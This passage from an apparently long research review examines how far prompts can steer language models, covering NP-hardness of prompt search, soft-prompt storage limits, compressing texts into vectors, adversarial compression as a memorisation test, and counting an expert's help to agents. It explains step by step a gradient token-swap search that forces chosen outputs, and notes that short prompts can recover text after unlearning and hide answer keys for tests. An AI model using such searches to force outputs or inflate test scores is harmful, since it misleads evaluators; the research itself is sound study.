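Branwen's question of whether any prompt works is also hard to settle by computation. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given transformer has a suitable hard prompt for a given task is NP-complete, if the prompt's length is limited to some fixed power of the answer's length. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in general. An efficient method for one such problem would give an efficient method for all of them. The result holds even for a task with only one question, and under greedy decoding.

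The proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a search for a prompt. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks whether one can choose true or false for each of a set of variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Yu and colleagues design a transformer whose vocabulary has a token for each variable and each condition. The transformer measures how much of the text each variable's token makes up, and it treats the variable as true if the token is common and as false if it is absent. It gives the next token of the required output a high probability only if these choices satisfy the next condition. To set B and D to true and the other variables to false, the prompt repeats the tokens for B and D many times. It works if these choices solve the puzzle. (The choices that make all variables true or all false need a separate check, which is easy.)

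The required output is a fixed list of tokens known in advance, so the only hard part is finding the prompt. Whoever finds it has solved the puzzle, and the transformer only checks the solution. This is an extreme case of a successful prompt that reflects the searcher's work.

Unless all NP-complete problems have efficient solutions, the theorem rules out an efficient general method for proving that no suitable prompt exists. It concerns the hardest cases, and its proof uses a specially designed network, so it doesn't show how hard it usually is to find a prompt for a trained model. It also doesn't cover methods that look only for the best prompt near their starting point.

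### How much a prompt can store

Limits on soft prompts can be proved by a finer kind of counting. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, start from the fact that when a transformer's inputs are bounded, a small change to the input changes the output by at most a constant L times as much. Prompts that differ very little therefore have the same effect to within an error ε, so there are only finitely many different prompts to count.

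Suppose the prompt has p vectors, each question and each answer has m vectors, and no vector is longer than r. The number of questions to which one prompt can make the transformer give arbitrary answers is then at most about

(p / m) × log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε)

Beyond this number, the share of possible answer lists that a prompt can produce falls exponentially. With L = 1,000, r = 30 and ε = 1, chosen only for illustration, a prompt of 100 vectors could store about 50 answers of ten vectors each. Storage grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, so no encoding can store more than a constant multiple of what a plain list of questions and answers stores.

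Meyer and colleagues also prove that storage is capped, however long the prompt. They present this as the first formal proof of a known weakness of language models, which often perform worse on very long prompts. But with the same illustrative values and vectors of 768 numbers, the cap is above 10³⁰⁰⁰ answers. A cap this high can't explain failures on prompts that anyone has used, though real models may store far less.

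A single layer is much more restricted. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that some one-layer transformers can't memorise certain pairs of examples with any soft prompt. The inputs in each pair share a token, and at that token the prompt shifts the output in the same direction for both, so it can't control the two answers independently. Meyer and colleagues extend this to layers with several attention heads and show that no soft prompt can produce most pairs of answers to such inputs.

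### Tasks that may need new weights

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats an ideally trained model as a Bayesian predictor. It gives a probability to each task it might be facing and revises these probabilities with every token, so a prompt acts as evidence about the task. If the target is a single task that could have come up in training, a long enough prompt of ordinary tokens can make the model predict almost perfectly, which is a very clear case of elicitation.

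Prompting can fail if the target is a mixture of tasks. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, with a new coin for each sequence and every bias equally likely. After h heads and t tails, an ideal predictor's belief about the probability q of heads is proportional to

qʰ (1 − q)ᵗ

This curve has a single peak, at h/(h + t). A sequence of mostly tails moves the peak towards 0.2, mostly heads moves it towards 0.8, and equal numbers of heads and tails put it at 0.5. So no sequence of flips can express "either 0.2 or 0.8, and nothing in between".

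The experiments agreed with this analysis. For a single coin with a bias of 0.2, a soft prompt of six vectors gave the best possible predictions, while none of the 64 hard prompts of six flips did. For an equal mixture of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, no prompt of either kind reached the optimum. Lengthening the soft prompt to 25 vectors didn't help, but adjusting the weights did. The trained network could predict either coin on its own, so the prompts' failure did not mean that it lacked the component skills.

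Genewein and colleagues expect that tasks requiring behaviour unlike anything in training will also need weight changes. They admit that it is hard to say what behaviour would count as new for the largest models.

They also tried soft prompts on an untrained transformer with random weights. For the two-coin mixture, they fitted the prompt on 256,000 sample sequences of 50 flips. The transformer then came close to the best possible predictions for up to 50 flips, but quickly got worse on longer sequences. Petrov and colleagues' idea that prompts mainly bring out skills from training can't explain this result, because the transformer had not been trained.

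### How the limits fit with the universality proofs

The counting argument is consistent with the proof by Qiu and colleagues that one transformer can run any program from its prompt, because their prompts can be as long as the program requires and most functions have no short program. Yu and colleagues prove something similar for finite tasks. Given a set of N questions and a maximum answer length, one can design a transformer and then prompt it to give any answers within that length. The prompt may be somewhat more than N times as long as the longest answer, which leaves room to write out all the answers.

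Another of their theorems seems to conflict with universality. If answers can be of any length, then for some sets of questions no fixed transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers, even when the prompt may grow as a fixed power of the answer's length. As the prompt grows, the outputs for two of the questions become more and more alike. Yu and colleagues see no contradiction, because the universality proofs use soft prompts or specially designed transformers. This explains only part of the conflict, since their theorem covers every transformer of the type they define, including designed ones.

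Two other differences probably matter more. Qiu and colleagues' transformer rescales its averages, which restores signals that a long text has weakened, while Yu and colleagues' definition of a transformer has no such step. Qiu and colleagues also use greedy decoding, so the right token only has to be slightly more probable than any other, while Yu and colleagues require the right answer to have a substantial probability.

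Hsu and Lai's random network has only one attention layer. Its prompt can't change the proportions of attention within the text, but it doesn't need to, because the calculation happens in the attention to the prompt, and that attention varies with the query. Petrov and colleagues' analysis allows for this variation when a prefix has more than one vector, but in the trained models they examined, the attention to each prefix vector was nearly the same whatever the input. Meyer and colleagues' storage limits don't apply to the construction either, because they assume a fixed error and a maximum size for the prompt vectors, while Hsu and Lai's vectors grow as the error shrinks.

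Some universality proofs rely on prompts too large to exist. Meyer and colleagues calculated how large a prompt one earlier construction would need to memorise two question–answer pairs of length two, using vectors the size of those in BERT-base, a 2018 language model. The prompt would contain more than 10^(10⁶⁴⁰) numbers, while the universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

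## How often a search finds a prompt for a chosen output

Deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, but that result concerns the hardest cases, so finding a prompt for a trained model could still be easy most of the time. Bhargava and colleagues measured how often a search succeeds by choosing target tokens for three models and using software to search for prompts of up to ten tokens that produce them. Other researchers have since optimised soft prompts for much longer targets and found that a single vector can make a model output more than a thousand tokens of a chosen text.

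### Two search algorithms

Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the" and the target is "piano". A prompt placed before this text succeeds if it makes "piano" the most probable next token. If the prompt is one token long, a program can try every token in the vocabulary and keep the one that gives "piano" the highest probability. The Falcon vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so it allows more than four billion two-token prompts, which is too many to try.

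For very short prompts, Bhargava and colleagues devised greedy back-generation, which repeats the one-token search. It keeps the best single token, tries every token in front of it, keeps the best pair, and continues building the prompt backwards. A three-token prompt takes about 197,000 trials, compared with 280 trillion to try every combination. The method never revises a choice, so it can miss two tokens that do little separately but work well together.

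For prompts of four or more tokens, an existing algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient worked better. It starts from random tokens and improves them by swaps:

1. For each position in the prompt, compute the gradient g, which describes how the target's probability responds to small changes in the vector of the token there.
2. Use g to estimate the effect of swapping in each other token in the vocabulary, and shortlist the 128 most promising ones for each position.
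3. Make 768 variants of the prompt, each with one swap picked at random from the shortlists.
4. Run the model on all the variants, and continue from the one that gives the target the highest probability.

The study repeated these steps 34 times. If the current token has the vector u, a candidate has the vector v, and the gradient is g, the estimated gain from the swap is (v − u)·g. For example, if u = (1, 0) and g = (0.5, 2), a candidate at (0, 1) has an estimated gain of 1.5 and a candidate at (2, 0) has 0.5, so the search would rank the first higher. A gradient is reliable only for small changes, but a swap replaces the whole vector, so the algorithm tests the variants on the model before it accepts one.

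At each prompt length, the search tests 26,112 variants, a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. For models with seven billion parameters, it took about two minutes per target on one graphics processor.

### Reaching a single token

Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for the shortest prompt that made the model produce a target token. They used back-generation for prompts of one to three tokens, then the gradient search for prompts of four, six, eight and ten. The targets were the token that came next in the article, the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability, or tokens drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking. The table shows how often the search found a prompt of at most ten tokens, and the number of cases.

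| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | 97.2% of 5,000 | 98.6% of 5,000 | 97.0% of 500 |
| The 75 likeliest tokens | 89.4% of 1,875 | 85.5% of 1,875 | 85.7% of 750 |
| Drawn from the whole ranking | 46.4% of 616 | – | – |

The figures for the true next token are the highest, but a language model often ranks that token near the top anyway, so in many cases the prompt probably had to raise its probability only a little. The figures for the 75 most likely tokens are more useful for interpreting a successful prompt. Each passage had 75 targets, and at most one of them was the token that came next in the article. For Falcon-7b, the search found prompts for about 67 of the 75 on average. A prompt that produces the true token is therefore poor evidence that the model knew it, because the search also finds prompts for most of the wrong targets.

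On a multiple-choice test, one letter is a complete answer. After a question with four options, all four letters are likely to rank high as next tokens, so a search given the answer key could probably find a prompt that produces the right letter for most questions. It could probably do the same with a false answer key.

The tokens drawn from the whole ranking were much harder to reach, but some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the tokens the search did reach, original rank had little to do with how long the prompt had to be.

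Every target was a single token, and the search still failed for more than half of those drawn from the whole ranking, so the results do not show that short prompts can produce almost any output. Longer outputs are much harder to produce because one prompt has to make each token the most probable in turn. The counting argument also shows that ten-token prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of all 20-token outputs.

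The percentages are lower bounds on what prompts can reach, because a search may miss prompts that work. Ten-token prompts vastly outnumber the 65,536 possible single-token targets, so a shortage of prompts can't explain the failures on single tokens. For the true next token, the share of failures fell by a roughly constant factor with each token added to the prompt, so longer prompts might have reached more targets.

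### A thousand tokens from one vector

Soft prompts are easier to optimise than hard prompts, because a program can adjust a vector in tiny steps instead of jumping from one token to another. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how long a text a single vector can hold. For each text, they put a separate vector in front of it and adjusted that vector to minimise the frozen model's total loss on the text. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens from published books. It worked equally well for fan fiction that appeared online after the model's training, so memorisation during training can't explain that result. Even for random sequences of words, the limit was 792 tokens. *Memory Tokens* (2025) reports the same effect in GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, with texts in English and Spanish.

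One vector can hold this much because it consists of thousands of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. An ordinary token from the model's vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most 17 bits, so the vector could in theory specify about 3,860 arbitrary tokens.

Kuratov and colleagues measured how far the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. For the book passages, the average reduction was 4,866 bits, about 7% of the theoretical maximum. That is roughly three bits per token, which is enough because the model can predict much of English prose by itself. Random words are much harder to predict, so fewer of them fit, but the reduction was similar, at 4,541 bits. A model reproduced a text in full when its total uncertainty about the text was below a limit specific to that model. The limit rose almost in proportion to the number of vectors,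 and with 16 vectors the smaller Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens.

These are encoded answers on a large scale. Nobody would say that Llama-3.1-8B knew a random list of words before the optimisation.

The figure of 1,568 tokens needs a correction. Kuratov and colleagues scored each token with the correct preceding text in place, and counted a text as reconstructed if more than 99% of its tokens were right. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at 1,568 tokens. They got 99.96% of tokens right by the original scoring, but only 40% on average under greedy decoding, where the model has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Results varied widely between texts, which suggests that most came out either almost complete or almost entirely wrong. The remaining errors tended to fall on the first or second token, and an error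 there usually made everything after it wrong.

Tarasov and colleagues avoided this by building up the text one token at a time. They optimised the vector until the model reproduced the first token, then added the second and continued from the same vector. They stopped when they could no longer get a perfect result within a fixed amount of computation. With this corrected method, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens without error under greedy decoding, nearly the same length as originally claimed.

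### Where the text comes from

In these experiments, a model that writes token by token can use what it has already written to predict what follows. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) removed that help in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*. They gave the model one vector e followed by many copies of a second vector m, and read off the whole text in a single pass, one token per position. Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of prose with at least 99% accuracy, and up to 512 tokens of random words. An error can't spread in this set-up because the model never reads its own output.

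Two different vectors were needed. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B, copies of a single vector reached an average accuracy of only 45%, even on texts of two tokens. One of the two vectors could be the same for many texts, at least if the optimiser tried enough random starting points, so the other can carry everything specific to the text.

Mezentsev and Oseledets ask whether the vectors contain the target tokens or describe a context from which the model generates the text. If the vectors contain the tokens, they note, all the work of generating language happens while the optimiser is finding the vectors. They had a model write several continuations of the same opening and found vectors for each. These vectors were closer together than vectors for equally similar texts with different openings, which suggests that the vectors contain some information about the context, even though the opening was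 never part of the target. But the search also found vectors that made the model produce random words, which have no meaningful context to describe.

*On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov, 2026) looks for meaning in the same kind of vectors by comparing those for paraphrases of one text. The m vectors tended to cluster by meaning, but the e vectors did so only weakly. Forcing e to resemble a standard numerical summary of the text's meaning made the reconstruction much less accurate. The evidence comes mostly from two-dimensional plots for one small model, so it gives only a rough idea of what the vectors contain.

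Tarasov and colleagues tested whether a model can use the content of a vector as well as repeat it. They took multiple-choice questions from HellaSwag, which tests how well a model can pick the sensible continuation of a text, made a vector for the text in each question, and placed it in front of that text. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, where guessing would give 25%. If the model could read the vector as a second copy of the text, adding it should have done no harm. On another test, which required a written answer, the model gave no valid answers with a vector for the whole prompt, whereas a random vector did little damage.

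The drop in HellaSwag accuracy came from the network's early layers. When Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector in the first several layers, accuracy recovered, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. The vector seems to force the output without giving the model information it can use for anything else.

The frozen model still has to decode the vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers, then trained it briefly to repair the damage. With one layer, the model could reproduce 119 tokens from a vector, with eight layers 625, and with all 36 layers 774. A soft prompt that produces a long text therefore depends on the weights for the ability to decode the text, not for the ability to work out what the text should be.

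### What readable prompts can reach

People usually steer a model with plain-language instructions. Two 2026 studies measured how well this works, and both found gaps even for simple requests.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, asked models for text with a particular property, such as a given formality on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured the result with software. If a reply missed the requested value, they told the model so in the next message, for up to five replies. An outcome counted as controllable if the model could reach it from at least 90% of possible conversation openings. Coverage is the share of the requested range that is controllable.

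A prompt optimiser can show only that an output is reachable, but this method can also give evidence that it isn't. Suppose the range of outcomes has N intervals, and m random requests never lead to a particular one. If that interval has a probability of at least p, the chance of missing it every time is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any such interval is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, one needs

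m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

For ten intervals, with p and δ both set to 0.05, this gives 104 requests. The theorem also requires m to be at least N. The conclusion applies only to the kind of request in the sample, so an unusual prompt that the sampling would almost never produce might still reach the missing interval.

Cheng and colleagues tested three models on formality, and none covered the full range within five replies when the prompt had no examples. With five scored examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The examples seem to have supplied part of the answer. In three conversations that the researchers read closely, Qwen3-4B generally took the example nearest to the requested formality and changed a few words. Asked for a formality of about 26%, it adapted the example "Wow I'm so tired", which scored 25%.

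Results on other tasks were uneven, even with five examples. When asked for a sentence with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B reached 61% coverage, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%. Qwen3-4B sometimes produced stock sentences about a quick brown fox. But it reached full coverage when asked for an even or odd number, while Gemma3-4B did not.

Coverage alone is also weak evidence that a model does what the user asks. Cheng and colleagues also tested image generators, and two of them produced every level of colour saturation, from grey to vivid, but the correlation between the requested and actual levels was below 0.1. These models could reach every level, but not on request, much as a program that prints random six-digit numbers will eventually print every six-digit product.

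*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared broad and narrow instructions. A broad one might ask for enthusiasm, a narrower one for celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest for the word "hooray". Another language model graded each reply from 0 to 4 on the requested trait, relevance to the user's question and fluency, and the study combined the three grades into one score. For Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored about 3 at every level of detail, compared with 0.8 without any steering. Scores fell sharply at the narrowest level only for methods that alter the model's internal activations.

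When the prompt had no examples, the three models' average grades for the trait itself were between 2.4 and 2.6 out of 4 on the narrowest sentiment instructions, such as the one to use "hooray". These grades are modest next to the search rates of Bhargava and colleagues, but the conditions were stricter because the same instruction had to work for 30 different questions, while a prompt optimiser can find a new string for every passage.

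So readable prompts did not fully control these models, and they appear to give less precise control than optimised vectors, although the comparison is indirect because neither study ran an optimiser on the same targets. The largest language model in either study had 14 billion parameters, making it much smaller than the strongest current models. Coverage rose steadily with size within the Qwen3 family, so the gaps may be smaller in larger models. Even at 14 billion parameters, Qwen3's average error on formality was about 0.25 without examples, compared with 0.33 for picking values at random.

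## Measuring how much of the answer the prompt supplies

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and someone wants to hide the answer key in a prompt. Each answer takes two bits, so the key takes 200 bits. A token in the Falcon models carries up to 16 bits, so 13 tokens can carry up to 208 bits, and the counting bound allows a 13-token prompt to contain the whole key.

If a model already gets 90 of the 100 questions right, the prompt only has to specify which ten answers are wrong and which of the other three letters is right in each case. That takes about 60 bits, or four tokens. Raising the score without reaching 100% can take even less. A model that guesses needs only about 24 bits to reach 50 right answers, and two tokens can carry 32. About one in 15 million random answer sheets has at least 50 right answers, so 24 bits are enough to point to one of these in a long list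 of random sheets.

Longer answers need much longer keys. The table below assumes 16 bits per prompt token. For the proofs, it also assumes that each answer token takes three bits to specify, roughly the figure from Kuratov and colleagues' experiments with passages from books.

| What the prompt has to encode | Bits | Tokens of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 100 yes-or-no questions | 100 | 7 |
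| Answers to 100 four-choice questions | 200 | 13 |
| Answers to 90 AIME questions (whole numbers from 0 to 999) | 897 | 57 |
| One proof of 2,000 tokens | 6,000 | 375 |
| 100 proofs of 2,000 tokens | 600,000 | 37,500 |

A 50-token limit on prompts therefore excludes even a single proof of this length, but leaves room for the answer key to 400 four-choice questions. The limit doesn't fully protect proofs either, because a proof has many acceptable versions and often depends on one idea. Yu and colleagues condensed solutions into hints about a tenth as long, and ten tokens may be enough to name the right substitution.

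All these figures are capacities, which matter only if the model can decode what the prompt stores. In a test, the model usually receives one question at a time. It would have to find that question's entry in the key from the same 13 tokens each time, in a code that nobody trained it to read. Models can read a key in plain text ("1 B, 2 D, 3 A" and so on), but that takes a few hundred tokens. A prompt's practical capacity probably lies between these extremes, and only experiments can show where.

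### The shortest prompt for a given text

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, wanted to test whether a model has memorised a piece of text, mainly with copyright disputes in mind. Since a prompt can contain the text it produces, they compare lengths. For a model M and a text y, let x* be the shortest prompt after which M outputs exactly y under greedy decoding. The adversarial compression ratio is

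ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

where the bars stand for the number of tokens. If the ratio is above 1, the prompt is shorter than the text, and they count the text as memorised. In their opening example, the four tokens "urgesTOBE quote!" produce the 12 tokens of "To be or not to be, that is the question.", a ratio of 3.

A search called MiniPrompt approximates x*. It starts with five random tokens and improves them for up to 200 steps with greedy coordinate gradient, the token-swapping algorithm that Bhargava and colleagues also used. If the prompt produces the text, the search restarts with one token fewer. If not, it restarts with five more tokens and more steps. For example, if the shortest prompt it can find has eight tokens, the search fails at five, succeeds at ten, nine and eight, fails at seven, and stops.

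They ran the search on the Pythia models, whose training data are public. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, 47% of 100 famous quotations had a ratio above 1, and the average ratio was 1.17. Some sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data also had ratios above 1, typically stock phrases that appear many times online. Larger models compressed more of the quotations. But the search never found a prompt shorter than the text for 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained.

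The random strings were almost certain to need prompts at least as long as themselves, because with Pythia's vocabulary the counting bound allows a shorter prompt for at most about one in 50,000 of them. The news sentences are a real test because English is predictable. If a small model needs about four bits per token to specify a news sentence, and a prompt token can carry almost 16, then one prompt token could in theory stand for nearly four tokens of news. But the search never got even slightly more than one token of news per prompt token. The prompts it finds evidently use only a small part of their capacity, which suggests that fitting an answer key into 13 tokens would be far harder than the arithmetic implies.

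The same calculation shows that information theory does not support the threshold of 1. A sentence of 16 tokens at four bits each contains 64 bits, which four or five prompt tokens could hold. Only a ratio above about 4 would show that the prompt did not supply everything unpredictable in the sentence. The threshold of 1 is based instead on the observation that searches don't compress text the model has not seen. Schwarzschild and colleagues leave the choice of threshold open, and when they set it to the ratio achieved by an ordinary compression program for short texts, far fewer texts counted as memorised.

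When they had ChatGPT paraphrase the 100 quotations, the share with a ratio above 1 fell from 47% to 11%, and the paraphrases' average ratio was 0.68. They take this drop as a sign that the ratio measures memory of exact wording. But the new paraphrases were presumably not in the training data, so the remaining 11% suggest that a text can be compressible without being memorised word for word, although some of them may have kept much of the original wording.

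Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They ran the search on Llama 2 13B for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" and got a 14-token prompt that produced the 17-token line, a ratio of 1.21. They also tried a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. A 22-token prompt produced the 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05.

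Cooper and colleagues had relaxed the criterion for success, so this is not quite a counterexample to the original claim. They required the geometric mean of the token probabilities to be at least 0.9, with each token predicted from the correct preceding text. Over 23 tokens, that guarantees only about a 9% chance of producing the whole sentence. They made the change because the original software was unreliable. In 11 of 16 runs, it marked a prompt as successful even though the prompt failed to reproduce the text under greedy decoding. Nobody knows whether this error affected the published Pythia figures.

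The prompt for Brunson's remark also contains many of the remark's words, including "allowed", "worst", "think" and "possible scenario", and the prompt for the line from *Hamlet* contains "TOBE", so part of each answer is openly in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues suggest adding λo to the prompt's length, where o is the number of tokens the prompt shares with the text and λ sets the size of the penalty. They have not tested this, and the penalty would apply to copied words but not to a disguised code.

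Their main proposal is to replace the fixed threshold with a comparison. One runs exactly the same procedure on the text in question and on N similar texts that the model can't have seen, and scores how easily the model produces each. Then one calculates

p = (1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A text that scores higher than all 99 comparison texts gets p = 0.01. Comparing with unseen texts controls for prompts that contain the answer, because these prompts work equally well for unseen texts. When Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat a passage, it exactly reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 later ones. The comparison also controls for predictable text. On Wikipedia, the base version of the model completed ten-token endings from unseen articles about 24% as often as endings from its training data.

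One could compare right and wrong answers in the same way. If a search finds a short prompt that makes a model output 217,916 after "347 × 628 =", this is weak evidence of skill unless the search usually fails, or needs longer prompts, for other numbers. Those numbers should be close to the right answer, since a model whose errors are around 1% gives higher probability to all nearby numbers.

Short prompts can be a sensitive test for text that a model has learned but no longer produces. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Phi-1.5 on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of this forgetting phase, the model reproduced none of the targeted answers exactly when asked the questions, yet the search still found short prompts that elicited a considerable share of them. Since the authors were fictitious, the model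 could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning, so it still held information that the ordinary questions no longer drew out.

### Counting from 1 to 1,000

A high ratio doesn't always come from a memorised text. In a footnote, Schwarzschild and colleagues mention the prompt "count from 1 to 1000", which a chat model can answer with the full list of numbers. The prompt has about ten tokens at most and the output has well over a thousand, so the ratio is above 100. They set such prompts aside as a grey area because they are interested in creative works.

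The list from 1 to 1,000 may well appear in the training data, but a model that counts equally well from 3,417 to 4,416 is probably following a procedure. The prompt names the procedure and gives the two endpoints, and the weights supply the rest. The ratio alone can't show whether the weights store the list itself or a method for producing it; that requires testing the model on different numbers.

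Repetition also produces high ratios. The prompt "Write 217,916 a hundred times" is short and produces a long output, but it contains the answer. A model that multiplies perfectly, meanwhile, can't get a high ratio for a single product, because the ratio can't exceed the number of tokens in the output, and 217,916 has only a few.

### The shortest program for a task

The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) relates the compression ratio to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea from one string to a whole task, so its measure fits the stricter condition that one prompt must work for many problems.

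A task T consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The score of a program is its expected score on an input from that distribution. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that achieves it:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program can also use a model's weights θ, without counting them towards its length, the minimum becomes C(T_δ | θ). The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

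I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Vergara-Browne and colleagues developed these definitions to make sense of the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that language models learn nearly everything during pre-training, their first, long phase of training on text, and that later training only brings out what they have already learned.

A prompt becomes a program in this sense when a short Python script loads the model, puts the prompt before each question and runs the model. The program's length is the length of the script plus that of the compressed prompt, not counting common software libraries. The model itself is used to compress the prompt, and a token to which it gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits. A token with a probability of one half therefore takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a million takes about 20. As a result, plain English compresses to far fewer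 bits than gibberish with the same number of tokens.

They looked for short programs that contain a prompt with solved examples, a few examples for fine-tuning the model, or small sets of extra weights. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, three pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without such a program. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%.

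Most of the shortest programs on the curve were prompts. The script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits, so if this program was also a prompt, the prompt itself took only about 650 bits. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, so such a rise means at least 560 more right answers. Even at five bits each, those answers would take 2,800 bits. A 650-bit prompt can't have held them unless the model supplied most of each one, and the prompt's examples came from separate training problems anyway. The capacity argument fails for a test of 100 four-choice questions, but it works here because the test is large and the prompt is short.

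The prompt could still have taught a method, but 650 bits are enough for only one or two worked examples. It seems more likely that the model could already solve most of these problems and the prompt mainly led it to show its work and give the answer in the expected form.

Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, six percentage points more than it reached with a program about 1/275 as long. The longer program could store every answer in the test many times over, so the only safeguard against its encoding the answers is that the training and test problems are kept separate. For Olmo3-7B, prompts did best at the shortest program lengths, but the gains were modest. Fine-tuning on a few examples did better at medium lengths, and adding extra weights did better at the longest.

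Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried Olmo3-7B with random weights. None of their methods, including further training, got it past 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pre-trained version. This doesn't contradict Hsu and Lai's proof about random networks, because the proof allows a prompt of any length and relies on someone who already knows the answers. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the random network reached 26.6%. Nonsense text can satisfy some of IFEval's rules, such as avoiding commas, so part of that score probably requires no skill.

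The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, the later phases that turn the model into an assistant, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. This may be partly because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems. A short prompt can therefore succeed because post-training recently added the relevant information to the weights. The skill is still latent, since the prompt doesn't supply it, but it is weak evidence of what the model learned in pre-training.

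### Why the measured lengths are upper bounds

No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task. Finding a program that reaches a given score only sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. A small length is still informative, because a better search could only reduce it, but a large one may just mean that nobody has found the right prompt yet. MiniPrompt can also miss the shortest prompt, so a text's true compression ratio may be higher than the measured one. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the search algorithm by swapping tokens at random instead of following gradients. The random search did slightly worse, but the pattern across the four kinds of text was the same.

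The other term in the difference, C(T_δ), is harder to estimate. Crediting a model with information about a task requires knowing that the task is complex without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues have no good way to estimate that complexity for word problems or translation, so they never report I(T_δ; θ) itself.

For some tasks, C(T_δ) is clearly small. One line of Python multiplies any two numbers, so a short program that gets a model to multiply is no evidence that the method came from the weights. If a task has only one question, its complexity can't be much more than the length of the answer, which is about 20 bits for a six-digit product, plus a small overhead. The model can't contain more information about the task than that, so when the answer is short, the model scores close to zero on this measure, however hard the problem was to solve.

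Changing the programming language also changes the complexity of every task, by at most a constant. That constant is negligible for programs of a million bits, but it can be larger than a short prompt. In the 4,358-bit program, the script may account for five-sixths of the length.

### Help from an expert

Prompt length is a poor guide to how much help a model received when that help comes in small pieces. An agent, a model that uses software tools over many steps, may fail a long task alone but complete it with a few hints from a person. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed a way to count such help. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests the method.

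Before each action, the model writes several candidates, which the software ranks by the probability the model gives them. A human expert then picks the first one that would advance the task. Picking the candidate at rank i counts as

log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

of help. The formula assigns rank i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), so the ranks get 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to one. The first candidate costs 1 bit, the third 3.6 and the tenth 6.8. If an expert picks ranks 1, 3 and 1 in a task of three steps, the total is 5.6 bits. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/48, which serves as an estimate of the agent's chance of completing the task alone.

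The model writes every word of the solution, but the expert's choices can still supply a large part of the answer. So can the choices of a program that tries many prompts and keeps the best.

Højmark and colleagues compared such estimates with the actual success rates of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten multi-step tasks, measured over 100 unaided runs of each task. The estimates were consistently too low and had little relation to the actual rates. One reason is that even the top-ranked action counts as one bit of help, although almost any action would do at an easy step. Ten easy steps add up to at least ten bits and reduce the estimate to about one in a thousand, even if the agent hardly needed help.

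An accurate count of the expert bits at each step would depend on how likely the model was to do something useful there anyway, and would be close to zero at an easy step. So a small total is good evidence that the agent solved most of the task itself, but a large total may only mean that the task was long.

The same principle applies to a hint in an ordinary prompt. Starting the answer to 347 × 628 with "217" supplies one bit if the model would have started that way half the time without the hint, and about ten bits if it would have done so only once in a thousand attempts, even though the hint is the same length in both cases.

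### Information gained from training examples

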